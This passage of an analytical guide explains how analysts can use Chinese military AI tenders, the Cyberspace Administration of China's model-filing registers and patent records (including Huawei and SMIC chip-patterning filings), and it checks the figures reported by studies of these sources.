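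In the same study, nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63%. The authors suggest that this challenges the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. However, they calculated the rates only for organisations that had won at least twice, and the notices list only the top three bidders. Both restrictions raise the success rates, so the comparison is weak evidence of a typical newcomer's chances.

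### Auditing the totals

Readers can check much of this study with simple arithmetic. McFaul and colleagues report that AI-related award notices rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and call this a 16% increase. The correct figure is 20.2%, or 210 more notices on a base of 1,039. Dividing 210 by the 2024 total gives 16.8%, which may explain the error.

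The comparison starts in May because the dataset lacks some contracts from January to April 2023, so comparing the two full years would have exaggerated the growth. Even the 20% rise may partly reflect changes in how many notices the PLA published or CSET collected.

The total value needs another check. According to the study, contract values rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, over the same "seven-month period", but May to December is eight months. Subtracting both amounts from the overall total leaves $189.5 million for the other 569 notices, or about $333,000 per notice, compared with $151,000 for those from May to December. A few large contracts may have come early in the year, or the value totals may cover seven months while the counts cover eight, in which case the two growth rates describe different periods.

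The study also has smaller discrepancies. The main text gives 1,560 winning organisations and the appendix 1,747, probably because the appendix counts subsidiaries separately from their parents. The study reports 423 contracts for research institutions, but its figures for the Chinese Academy of Sciences (92), seven defence universities (114) and all other research institutions (224) add up to 430. None of the discrepancies changes the ranking of suppliers, but anyone quoting a growth rate or a subtotal should recalculate it first.

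### Tracing who owns a supplier

The supplier named in an award notice may be linked to a better-known company. To trace its ownership, an analyst looks up its full Chinese name in the company register, lists its shareholders, and repeats the search for each shareholder until the chain ends with a person or a government body. Past owners and former names also matter, because a company can formally sell a subsidiary but keep working closely with it.

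iFlytek Digital shows why. It won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, for projects including speech translation and decision support. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the US government put on its Entity List of restricted organisations in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new owner. A search for iFlytek among the current shareholders would find nothing, whereas a search for the people behind them would find the connection.

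To find more subsidiaries, McFaul and colleagues looked up companies with a single contract if the first four characters of their names matched those of a company already on their list. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it misses some relationships. iFlytek Digital's Chinese name starts with 合肥讯飞 and iFlytek's with 科大讯飞, so the method would not link them. It can also suggest false matches, such as between CETC and China Electronics Corporation, which are separate state-owned groups whose Chinese names both begin with 中国电子.

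The label "nontraditional vendor" can mislead because it depends on what a company discloses. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts. The company later received large investments from two regional governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. It still counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect ties to the state.

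### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposals (RFPs) reveal more about the PLA's plans than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the documents and read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because some RFPs were too vague and others covered several at once. Their survey therefore identifies themes but can't show which kinds of AI the PLA wanted most.

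The requests include software to predict social unrest from news and social media, sensors to detect American ships and submarines, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the authors found no requests for major weapons. They infer that the PLA was mostly experimenting, which fits this evidence well.

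Probasco and colleagues define "AI-related" in the same words as the study of award notices, so the totals are worth comparing. There were more than three RFPs for every published award in the same two years. This ratio is a good reason not to report a request as a purchase, but it is not a success rate. Some tenders fail, and buyers may then post them again. Some awards came after 2024 or never became public, and the award data also has the gap in early 2023.

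The RFPs are no longer online, and the authors omit references to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. Readers can contact the authors with questions, but they can't independently check quotations the way they can check the contracts in the 2021 dataset.

In April 2026 CSET reported on more recent requests, many of which named Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate text, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range (a training ground for computer attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and other large models.

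McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls bar from China. It wanted to use them with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The DeepSeek model was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 model, in which case the laboratory was also asking for an American model.

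The size of an order helps show its purpose. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The laboratory could run several copies of the model or adapt it to its own data, but 16 chips are far too few to train a frontier model from scratch; Meituan used 50,000 to train LongCat 2.0.

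In July 2024, another unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Ten million core hours equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which roughly a dozen modern servers could provide.

These requests are good evidence that the PLA has some interest in American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on them. Many of the procurement documents give his argument some support by requiring domestic technology, but other military buyers clearly wanted Nvidia's products. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips. The documents also can't show that the laboratory received its 16 H100s.

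The paper further argues that restricting chip exports to China's commercial developers would also slow the PLA, because the PLA adopts their models. This is plausible for future models, but it does not apply to the open-weight models the PLA has already downloaded, and many of the tasks in the RFPs, such as translation and document writing, may not need anything newer. The argument's strength depends on how much a better model would improve military performance, and procurement notices contain almost no information about that.

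### The House report on Zhipu

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives released *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes it mainly as an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report also makes claims about Zhipu and the PLA, only some of which rest on tenders.

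IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in October 2024 a military buyer asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. The notice is evidence that part of the PLA wanted GLM. It doesn't show that Zhipu sold anything to the PLA, because Zhipu had already released versions of GLM that any contractor could download and install. To establish a sale, an analyst would need to find the matching award notice and check whether the winner was Zhipu, one of its subsidiaries or an unrelated contractor.

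The committees' more serious claim is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

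A tender notice for office software can't confirm who visited a company's headquarters two years later, and the committees presented the visits separately from the purchasing records. IANS's account gives no source for the visits. The evidence may not be public, because the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex. The public annex on Zhipu is also very short, starting on the same page as the next annex.

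If the committees use "moderate confidence" as US intelligence agencies do, they mean the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the quality or corroboration for a stronger judgement. Even if the visits happened, they could have been sales meetings, training sessions or something closer to joint work. A cyber unit would have had an obvious reason to be interested, because the US standards agency has called a Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

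The later tenders do not settle Zhipu's relationship with the PLA either. IANS describes requests for DeepSeek and Qwen in January 2026, for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models in May, and for DeepSeek or Qwen in a medical system in July. None of them mentions Zhipu's GLM. The PLA may have lost interest in Zhipu's models, but a unit with a direct channel to the company would also have little need to advertise for them. The public evidence supports the claim that a PLA buyer sought Zhipu's models in 2024, but not the claim that Zhipu works for the PLA.

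The House report also shows how easily the same evidence can be counted twice. It cites a notice dated 10 July for a military cyber range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". CSET found the same two phrases in the March 2025 notice from Anhui. The buyer may have reissued the tender, or another unit may have copied the wording. Until someone compares the buyers and project numbers, the two notices should not count as separate purchases.

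### Why tenders say little about the best models

DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies and seldom buy anything by public tender. They can order chips, rent data centres and pay for training data without publishing a notice. Universities and state laboratories often have to publish their purchases, so their tenders are useful for studying the chip supply, but these institutions do not train China's leading commercial models.

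Military contracts are also small compared with the money available to these developers. The $535.5 million in published awards over two years is less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek reportedly raised in its second funding round. A fall in PLA purchases would therefore be weak evidence that a leading developer was running out of money.

Frontier developers rarely need to appear as sellers, because contractors can install open-weight models without them. Analysts should therefore search RFPs for model names as well as checking the list of winners. The initial keyword list in the 2025 study includes 大模型 (large model) and 盘古 (PanGu, Huawei's model family), but not DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or Kimi. That was a minor omission for 2023 and 2024, when few foreign analysts had heard of DeepSeek. Anyone reusing the list for later years should add these names, since a buyer might ask for DeepSeek without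 using any of the general terms.

Even many requests for one model would be weak evidence that it was the best available, because buyers also care about whether a model is free, runs offline and works on their existing servers. For example, the May 2025 request from the laboratory that wanted 16 H100s is a poor guide to what DeepSeek could do at the time. The laboratory asked for models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, although DeepSeek had released one with 671 billion that January.

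## State registers of AI models and algorithms

Any company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This includes companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which can stay out of public tenders. The CAC publishes the entries it accepts in free public lists, which cover the leading developers and thousands of obscure companies in the same format.

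### Who has to file

The filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials interpret broadly. People in the industry told Bit Wise that the category may include some products meant only for business customers. A company that installs a model purely for its own staff doesn't currently have to file anything, according to the law firm Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*.

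The CAC runs two registers, and many products appear in both. The older one began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules cover the software behind news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shopping, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A company files within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing is not permission to launch. The first public batch, released in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

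In January 2023, new rules extended this register to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Both the provider, which serves the users, and the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology to other businesses, must file. Baidu filed its Ernie model once in each role. A single batch in August 2024 added 487 deep-synthesis entries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024).

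The newer register covers generative AI services, which officials test before launch under the August 2023 rules. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the steps. The company assesses its own model, then gives the provincial cyberspace office its documents and test accounts. Some of these accounts leave out the company's extra content filters so that officials can see what the model produces without them. If the model passes, the CAC repeats the review and issues a filing number.

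A product that only calls a filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) goes through an easier process called registration (登记). The local office handles it and doesn't require a security assessment report. A bank that connects its public app to DeepSeek's filed model, for example, would register the app. English texts often confuse the two processes. Beijing's city government describes its filed models as "registered", so an analyst should check whether the Chinese term is 备案 (filing) or 登记 before comparing two totals.

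### What an entry contains

Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot has an entry in each register. The details below come from the company's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi*.

| Field | Generative AI register | Deep-synthesis register |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Moonshot (Kimi Large Model) | Moonshot Language Model Algorithm-2 |
| Number | Beijing-MoonShot-20231016 | 110108896786101240023 |
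| Date | 3 November 2023 | June 2024 |
| Company | Beijing Moonshot Technology | Beijing Moonshot Technology |

Outsiders can also see the province and, for some entries, a short description, the company's role, and the app or website that contains the product. Companies in the algorithm register must publish a brief account of how the algorithm works and its purpose. Part of the deep-synthesis number, 110108, is the official code for Beijing's Haidian district, and the 24 near the end matches the year.

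An analyst who looked at only one of Moonshot's register entries could easily misdate the company's arrival. The number on the generative AI entry appears to contain the date 16 October 2023, 18 days before the filing date. The deep-synthesis entry came seven months after that filing date, and its name suggests that there was an earlier algorithm.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires apps to display the name and filing number of the filed model they use. Analysts can therefore identify the developer of the model behind a hospital's or bank's chatbot, although the number of apps using a model doesn't show how many people use those apps.

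Officials receive far more than they publish, including information about training data, lists of blocked keywords and the questions used to test the model. The public entry has no field for parameter count, computing power or test results.

### Trivium's dataset

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the generative AI records from both registers up to April 2025 into a spreadsheet that anyone can download. It lists 3,739 "generative algorithmic tools", 3,234 from the deep-synthesis register and 505 from the generative AI register.

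The CAC had accepted only 346 generative services by 31 March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The other 159 records are probably local registrations of products that call someone else's model. Trivium warns of "a few duplicates", but there could be hundreds, because companies typically complete an algorithm filing before they file a generative model. The number of distinct tools is therefore lower than the 3,739 records.

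The records name 2,353 companies. Trivium rounded this down to about 2,000 because large groups file through several subsidiaries. To find the more serious developers, it then selected the 1,104 tools offered to other businesses, which came from roughly 650 companies. It reasoned that a company doing advanced work will probably sell access to other developers, while a company with only a consumer app may have built it on someone else's model. This is a sensible rough filter, but a small company selling a face-swapping service to other businesses would also pass it.

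Trivium added its own sector labels by asking DeepSeek's model to assign each tool to one sector, then checked 500 of the 3,739 labels. It found the model "fairly" accurate but published no error rate, even though 500 labels would have been enough for a good estimate. The model placed 2,053 tools, about 55%, in two broad categories: general-purpose AI and multimedia. Education had 222 tools and health had 203, a difference too small to mean much without an error rate.

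Trivium identified state ties through bulk searches of official databases and classified about 834 tools, or 22%, as state-affiliated. The definition includes companies in which a state fund holds a small minority stake, so the figure is a poor measure of government control. Trivium also reports a total of 75 tools for the three state telecoms companies, but its separate counts of 41, 38 and 6 add up to 85.

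The company named in a record may have done little of the development. PetroChina, for instance, filed an oil and gas model built with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. The term 大模型 (large model) appears in 971 records, but Trivium suspects that most are lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Beijing's figures support this suspicion. Developers had fine-tuned 109 of the city's 201 filed models in January 2026 from models already on file and built the other 92 independently, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

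### ChinaTalk's analysis

In *China's AI Landscape*, an article for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab built partly on Trivium's data and examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. The increase since April roughly matches Trivium's estimate of 250 to 300 new tools a month.

Qian separated models that companies had trained or fine-tuned from products that used an existing model unchanged. New products surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new models about six months after. Reviews usually took two to three months for products and two to five for models, so the timing fits companies rushing to adopt DeepSeek or compete with it. R1 may not be the only cause, because China's premier, Li Qiang, also urged the large state-owned companies in February 2025 to spend more on AI and experiment with it.

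Private companies filed most of the models, and Qian concludes that they, rather than the state, drive Chinese AI development. The data supports this only for services offered to the public, because the register excludes military systems and unreleased research. A count of filings also can't show whether officials influenced a private company's decisions.

Qian also argues that most leading developers prefer specialised products to ever larger language models. However, a company may need only one entry for a general model but ten for ten small shopping or video tools. Counting entries therefore makes specialised work look more important than it would if analysts could count money or chips.

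The choice of register also affects the count. Qian found three models from China Mobile and five from China Telecom in the generative register. Trivium, which also counted deep-synthesis tools, had earlier found 41 from China Mobile and 38 from China Telecom.

### The official totals

The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, and local offices had registered 435 products, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). MLex dates the count from April 2024, but the total includes earlier filings. China Daily reported 64 services by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024, and the 446 added in 2025 bring the total to 748.

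By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier 2026 figures come from the regulator's notices, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the same outlets' reports for the months between.

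| Period | New filings | New registrations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | MLex |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | Digital Policy Alert |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | Yicai |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | Yicai |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Registrations overtook filings in the summer, so more companies are now adding an existing model to a product than filing a new one. Trivium had expected a shift from basic models to applications and a slowdown in filings of basic models. Total filings have not slowed, with 497 in the first ten months of 2026 compared with 446 in all of 2025. But many of these may be fine-tuned versions of older models, so Trivium could still be right about basic models.

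The 2026 additions account for the whole increase in both totals. The CAC therefore doesn't seem to subtract services that close, so the 1,245 may include some that no longer operate.

### Would the register have picked out DeepSeek?

Trivium's counts for April 2025 allow a simple test of whether the number of entries predicts capability.

| Company | Entries in both registers |
|---|---|
| Alibaba and its affiliate Ant | 66 |
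| Tencent | 52 |
| NetEase | 37 |
| Baidu | 24 |
| ByteDance | 20 |
| Zhipu | 14 |
| MiniMax | 5 |
| Meituan | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 3 |
| Moonshot | 3 |

Ranking companies by number of entries would have put DeepSeek and Moonshot last, and NetEase, which Trivium did not consider a notable AI innovator, far ahead of both. The count mostly reflects how many subsidiaries and apps a company has. Alibaba builds strong models, but it came first because it has many of both. Its 66 entries include a customer service chatbot for its Tmall shopping site, a tool that writes minutes of video meetings and an assistant for restaurants on its delivery platform.

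Trivium's filter for business tools is better for finding candidates than for identifying serious developers. Even if it retained all of the roughly 15 serious developers known today, its precision would be only about 2%, because it selected some 650 companies. An analyst would need other evidence to choose among them.

Early filing doesn't reliably identify the strongest developers. Zhipu and MiniMax filed nearly a year before most other start-ups, which Qian takes as a sign of technical readiness and skill with regulators. Both are still leading developers, but an analyst who ranked start-ups by filing date in late 2024 would have placed them above DeepSeek just before it released R1.

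The date of DeepSeek's first entry is less clear. Xinhua listed it among the services on file by 31 March 2025, which gives only the latest possible date. Even if the CAC accepted DeepSeek that day, a review of two to five months would mean the company applied between late October 2024 and late January 2025. Qian found that most leading developers entered the system in mid-to-late 2024, so DeepSeek was probably on file before R1 made it famous. Neither Qian's article nor Trivium's gives the exact date, but Trivium's spreadsheet has a field for the date the CAC approved each tool.

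Knowing the date would have told an analyst little about DeepSeek's prospects. Moonshot had as many entries as DeepSeek, and 01.AI, another start-up, had four. The standard fields could not have shown that DeepSeek's models were unusually good or cheap to train, so any public warning had to come from other sources, such as the company's papers and released models.

The register is more useful for noticing companies that analysts might otherwise overlook. Meituan had five entries in April 2025, more than a year before it released LongCat 2.0.

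### Late dates and missing systems

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry in the generative register, as do successive versions of Qwen or Kimi. The deep-synthesis register was supposed to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers filed them, and only in 2022 and 2023. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded one amended generative filing. So an analyst who sees no new entries from Moonshot can't conclude that it has stopped improving its models.

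Review takes time, so the dates in the registers fall some time after a company finishes a model. Qian suggests assuming a delay of about three months, although cases vary widely. The process may be getting faster, at least in Beijing, where officials had cut the average to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The date can still come before the launch, because a company that follows the rules waits for acceptance before opening a new service to the Chinese public.

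National publication adds another delay. A service that the CAC accepted on 1 September 2026 might not have appeared in a national notice until 20 November, 80 days later. Provincial offices publish their own lists more often, so those lists are better for finding recent filings. For example, Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported Beijing's 28 October count of 325 services the next day.

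The registers omit internal company tools, military systems, services offered only abroad and unreleased models, and failed applications are never made public. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% had completed filing. Some of the rest may have been waiting for approval, but universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

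Other companies ignore the rules. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered several unfiled services to stop, including one that offered ChatGPT. The CAC dealt with more than 14,000 products in the first stage of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is nearly nine times the number of generative filings and registrations at the end of June. Many of those products may have broken content rules rather than filing rules, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many services are missing from the registers.

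### Subsidies for filing

Some local governments pay companies for getting a model on file. Qian found dozens of cities offering 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for basic models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. This threshold is low, since leading developers train on trillions of tokens.

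Qian compares these rewards with an estimate that R1 cost less than $300,000 to train. The comparison makes the rewards look more generous than they are, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which had cost far more to train. A reward of 5 million yuan is trivial for a frontier developer but could exceed what a small company spends on fine-tuning a free model, so the subsidies probably add more minor models to the register than important ones.

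Local government rewards for filing distort comparisons between places. Five provinces account for more than 80% of the models and products in Qian's data, and their wealthier local governments can afford the largest rewards. But those provinces also have many of China's engineers and technology companies, and Qian doesn't estimate how many filings would have happened without the money. Researchers could estimate this by comparing filings in similar districts before and after only one of them raised its reward.

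Local officials cite the number of filed models as evidence of innovation, so they have a reason to present it favourably. In January 2026 the city of Beijing put its share of the national total at 30%, but it had 201 of the 748 services on file at the end of 2025, or 27%. The city may have divided by an older national total.

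## Patents and research papers

The CAC's registers cover products that a company is ready to offer the public. Patents and research papers can reveal technical work at an earlier stage and who is doing it. But companies choose what to patent and publish based on money, law and secrecy as well as the quality of the research.

### Applications, grants and families

A patent application describes an invention and contains numbered claims, which define what the applicant wants to stop others from copying. An examiner then decides whether the invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. Chinese document numbers end in A for published applications, B for granted patents, and U for utility models, which are cheaper, shorter-lived rights that officials grant without a full examination.

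An applicant who files for a patent in one country normally has 12 months to file in others and keep the original filing date. All the filings for one invention make up a patent family. The European Patent Office's *EP 3933887 B1* (2024) gives the history of one family, for a method of making semiconductor devices. The applicant filed in China in November 2019, filed an international application nine months later and received a European patent in January 2024. The family also includes an American filing, so an analyst who counts filings instead of families could count this invention four times.

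Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. For example, a Shenzhen chipmaker filed *CN 121985792 A* (Zhou, Fu and Zhang, 2026) on 29 October 2024, and it became public on 5 May 2026. Some applications appear sooner because applicants can ask for early publication. A Shandong University faculty page lists a semiconductor patent that China's patent office published and granted about three months after filing.

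The international route can add to the delay. An applicant has at least 30 months from the first filing to bring an international application into the Chinese system, and the application gets a Chinese number only when it enters that system. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international applications, publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, so someone who searches only the Chinese database can find it a year later than they could have through WIPO.

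### Finding a developer's filings

The chipmaker's record lists the owner only as 深圳市鹏芯微集成电路制造有限公司, so searching for PXW or Pengxinwei, the names English-language reports usually use, isn't enough. One of the four inventors asked to remain anonymous.

As with tenders, the search should cover subsidiaries and former owners as well as the company itself. ByteDance, for example, has filed through 北京有竹居网络技术有限公司 (Beijing Youzhuju Network Technology), whose name does not show the connection. For early work by DeepSeek, the search should include the companies of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of.

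The next step is to search for each inventor named in these filings, which can uncover affiliates that the register search missed. Many Chinese people share the same name, so a match is convincing only if the co-inventors or the technical subject also fit.

### Why raw counts mislead

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts about 14,000 generative AI patent families published in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 of those published in 2024 and 2025, or about three-quarters. For AI as a whole, Stanford University's 2025 AI Index attributes 69.7% of the patents granted in 2023 to China.

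These figures show that Chinese organisations file many patents, but are a poor guide to who builds the best models. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, is the largest owner in WIPO's ranking, with 2,985 patent families, almost all of which it filed in 2023. These filings lifted Japan from fourth to third among inventor locations. Without them, Japan's total for 2025 would have been under 900 instead of 3,835. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings in late 2025.

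WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies on trade secrets and speed rather than patents. This makes sense for training methods, because a company would have to disclose a method to patent it and would struggle to prove that a rival had used it. DeepSeek and other open-weight developers can instead publish a method in a paper, which generally prevents anyone else from patenting it later.

Chinese companies have also had financial reasons to file weak patents. Local governments paid for applications for years. In January 2021, the national patent office told them to stop by that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Patents can help a company qualify as a high-technology enterprise, which cuts its corporate tax rate from 25% to 15%. Either incentive can lead a company to split one modest invention into several applications.

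### Better measures than volume

A granted patent is better evidence than an application because an examiner has at least compared the invention with earlier work. But a grant can take years, and many owners never use their patents. An owner who keeps paying a patent's annual fees probably still sees some value in it.

Filing abroad is expensive, so it suggests that the applicant expects the invention to earn money there. By WIPO's count, about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 (3,297) had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. The share was about 14% in 2023, so domestic filings grew faster than international ones. Part of the fall may be temporary, because some applicants file at home first and abroad later. Counting foreign filings can also undervalue the patents of a company like Huawei, which may have little reason to protect an invention in countries where sanctions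 limit its business.

Citations from later patents show whether other inventors built on an idea, or at least whether an examiner thought their work resembled it. They take years to accumulate, so comparisons should cover patents of the same age and field. Legal caution can also affect what applicants mention. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of US patent documents for the names of language models found almost no mentions of Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies often mentioned them in papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance staff discourage such references. The publication delay may also explain some of the gap, because an application that named DeepSeek in February 2025 would normally have stayed unpublished until August 2026.

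For a single important invention, nothing replaces reading the claims, preferably with an engineer.

### Huawei, SMIC and finer chips

Patents gave some early warning about the Chinese chips that AI developers increasingly depend on. Chipmakers print patterns on silicon by shining light through a mask. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese factories instead use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength limits how closely they can print lines.

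Engineers measure this spacing as pitch, the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is 2*k*λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures the range of angles the lens can use, and *k* depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. A good DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and has an NA of 1.35, which gives a theoretical limit of about 71.5 nm and a practical limit of about 76 nm.

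Self-aligned patterning gets around this limit. The factory prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, so the pitch halves to about 38 nm. Repeating the process on those walls halves it again, to about 19 nm. The two rounds together are called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). If a chip made without EUV has wires between 19 and 38 nm apart, the factory probably used SAQP or something similar.

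In March 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that Huawei and SiCarrier had both sought patents on this technique. SiCarrier is a state-backed chip equipment maker that works with Huawei. The table compares the filings with the chips made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Huawei files its application |
| 2022 | SMIC's first 7 nm chips come to light |
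| August 2023 | Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro, with a chip from SMIC's second 7 nm process |
| Late 2023 | SiCarrier receives its patent, according to Bloomberg |
| 22 March 2024 | China's patent office publishes Huawei's application |
| December 2025 | TechInsights confirms that Huawei's Kirin 9030 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process |
| June 2026 | SemiAnalysis publishes measurements that fit quadruple patterning |

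TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Huawei filed the application in September 2021, 30 months before China's patent office published it. That gap is usual for an international application, so WIPO may well have published the same invention around March 2023, a year before the press noticed it.

SiCarrier's dates are less certain. Asia Times' *China to make 5nm chips with SAQP process* (2024) also dates SiCarrier's filing to September 2021, but this may be Huawei's date misattributed to SiCarrier. Specialists cite the SiCarrier document as CN117080054A. The final A denotes a published application, so the number alone doesn't confirm that the patent was granted.

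The news reports gave no warning of the 7 nm chip in the Mate 60 Pro. In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, James described the chip as the product of multiple patterning. Bloomberg's article appeared about seven months after the phone went on sale. An analyst who had found an international publication in March 2023 would have known, about five months before the phone's release, that Huawei was studying a more advanced version of the technique.

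The warning was much more useful for the next generation of chips. Huawei's application was published in China nearly 21 months before TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, then cut through a Kirin 9030 and measured its finest wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm. The previous process had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can achieve. The transistor fins were about 32 nm apart, which is consistent with printing lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing twice.

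The filings indicated the right technique, but the headlines about 5 nm chips were too optimistic. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre. This is slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, but well below the 137.8 million they estimate for a possible successor that would match TSMC's 5 nm process. They also found that SMIC needed a more complex process to reach this density.

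A teardown that finds wires 32.5 nm apart can't show whose version of quadruple patterning SMIC used, because that spacing is consistent with SiCarrier's method, Huawei's and the classic technique. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by chentfred, explains that SiCarrier's method differs from the classic one because it cuts the first set of film walls before depositing the second. SiCarrier's method could produce wires 28 nm apart with only three masks.

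The older technique was also publicly known. A commenter in *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips* (Nenni), a thread on a semiconductor forum, traced the first paper on it to 2011. Bloomberg's article also quoted Citigroup analysts who already expected Chinese chipmakers to rely on it. An engineer who knew that EUV was unavailable could have guessed this without reading any patents. The filings mainly added evidence that Huawei and a supplier were working on the problem themselves.

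Patents are also more likely to describe unusual methods than practical ones. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred examines a patent application, first filed in October 2024, in which SMIC aims for a 24 nm pitch. He describes a simpler sequence of steps that would do the same job, but considers it too mundane to patent. If SMIC's engineers agree, the factory may use a process that appears in none of its filings. The application is still a useful sign of SMIC's ambitions, and analysts can check it against future teardowns.

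The press can also mistake an old filing for a new one. In December 2025, *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV* (Li) called a Huawei application from June 2022 "newly released". It was probably the international application that commenters in Nenni's thread had discussed in March 2024. A second thread that year, *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* (Nenni), appears to concern the same application. If so, the claimed capability went from 3 nm to 2 nm without any change in the document. Searching for the application number would have revealed the repetition.

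### How analysts map research papers

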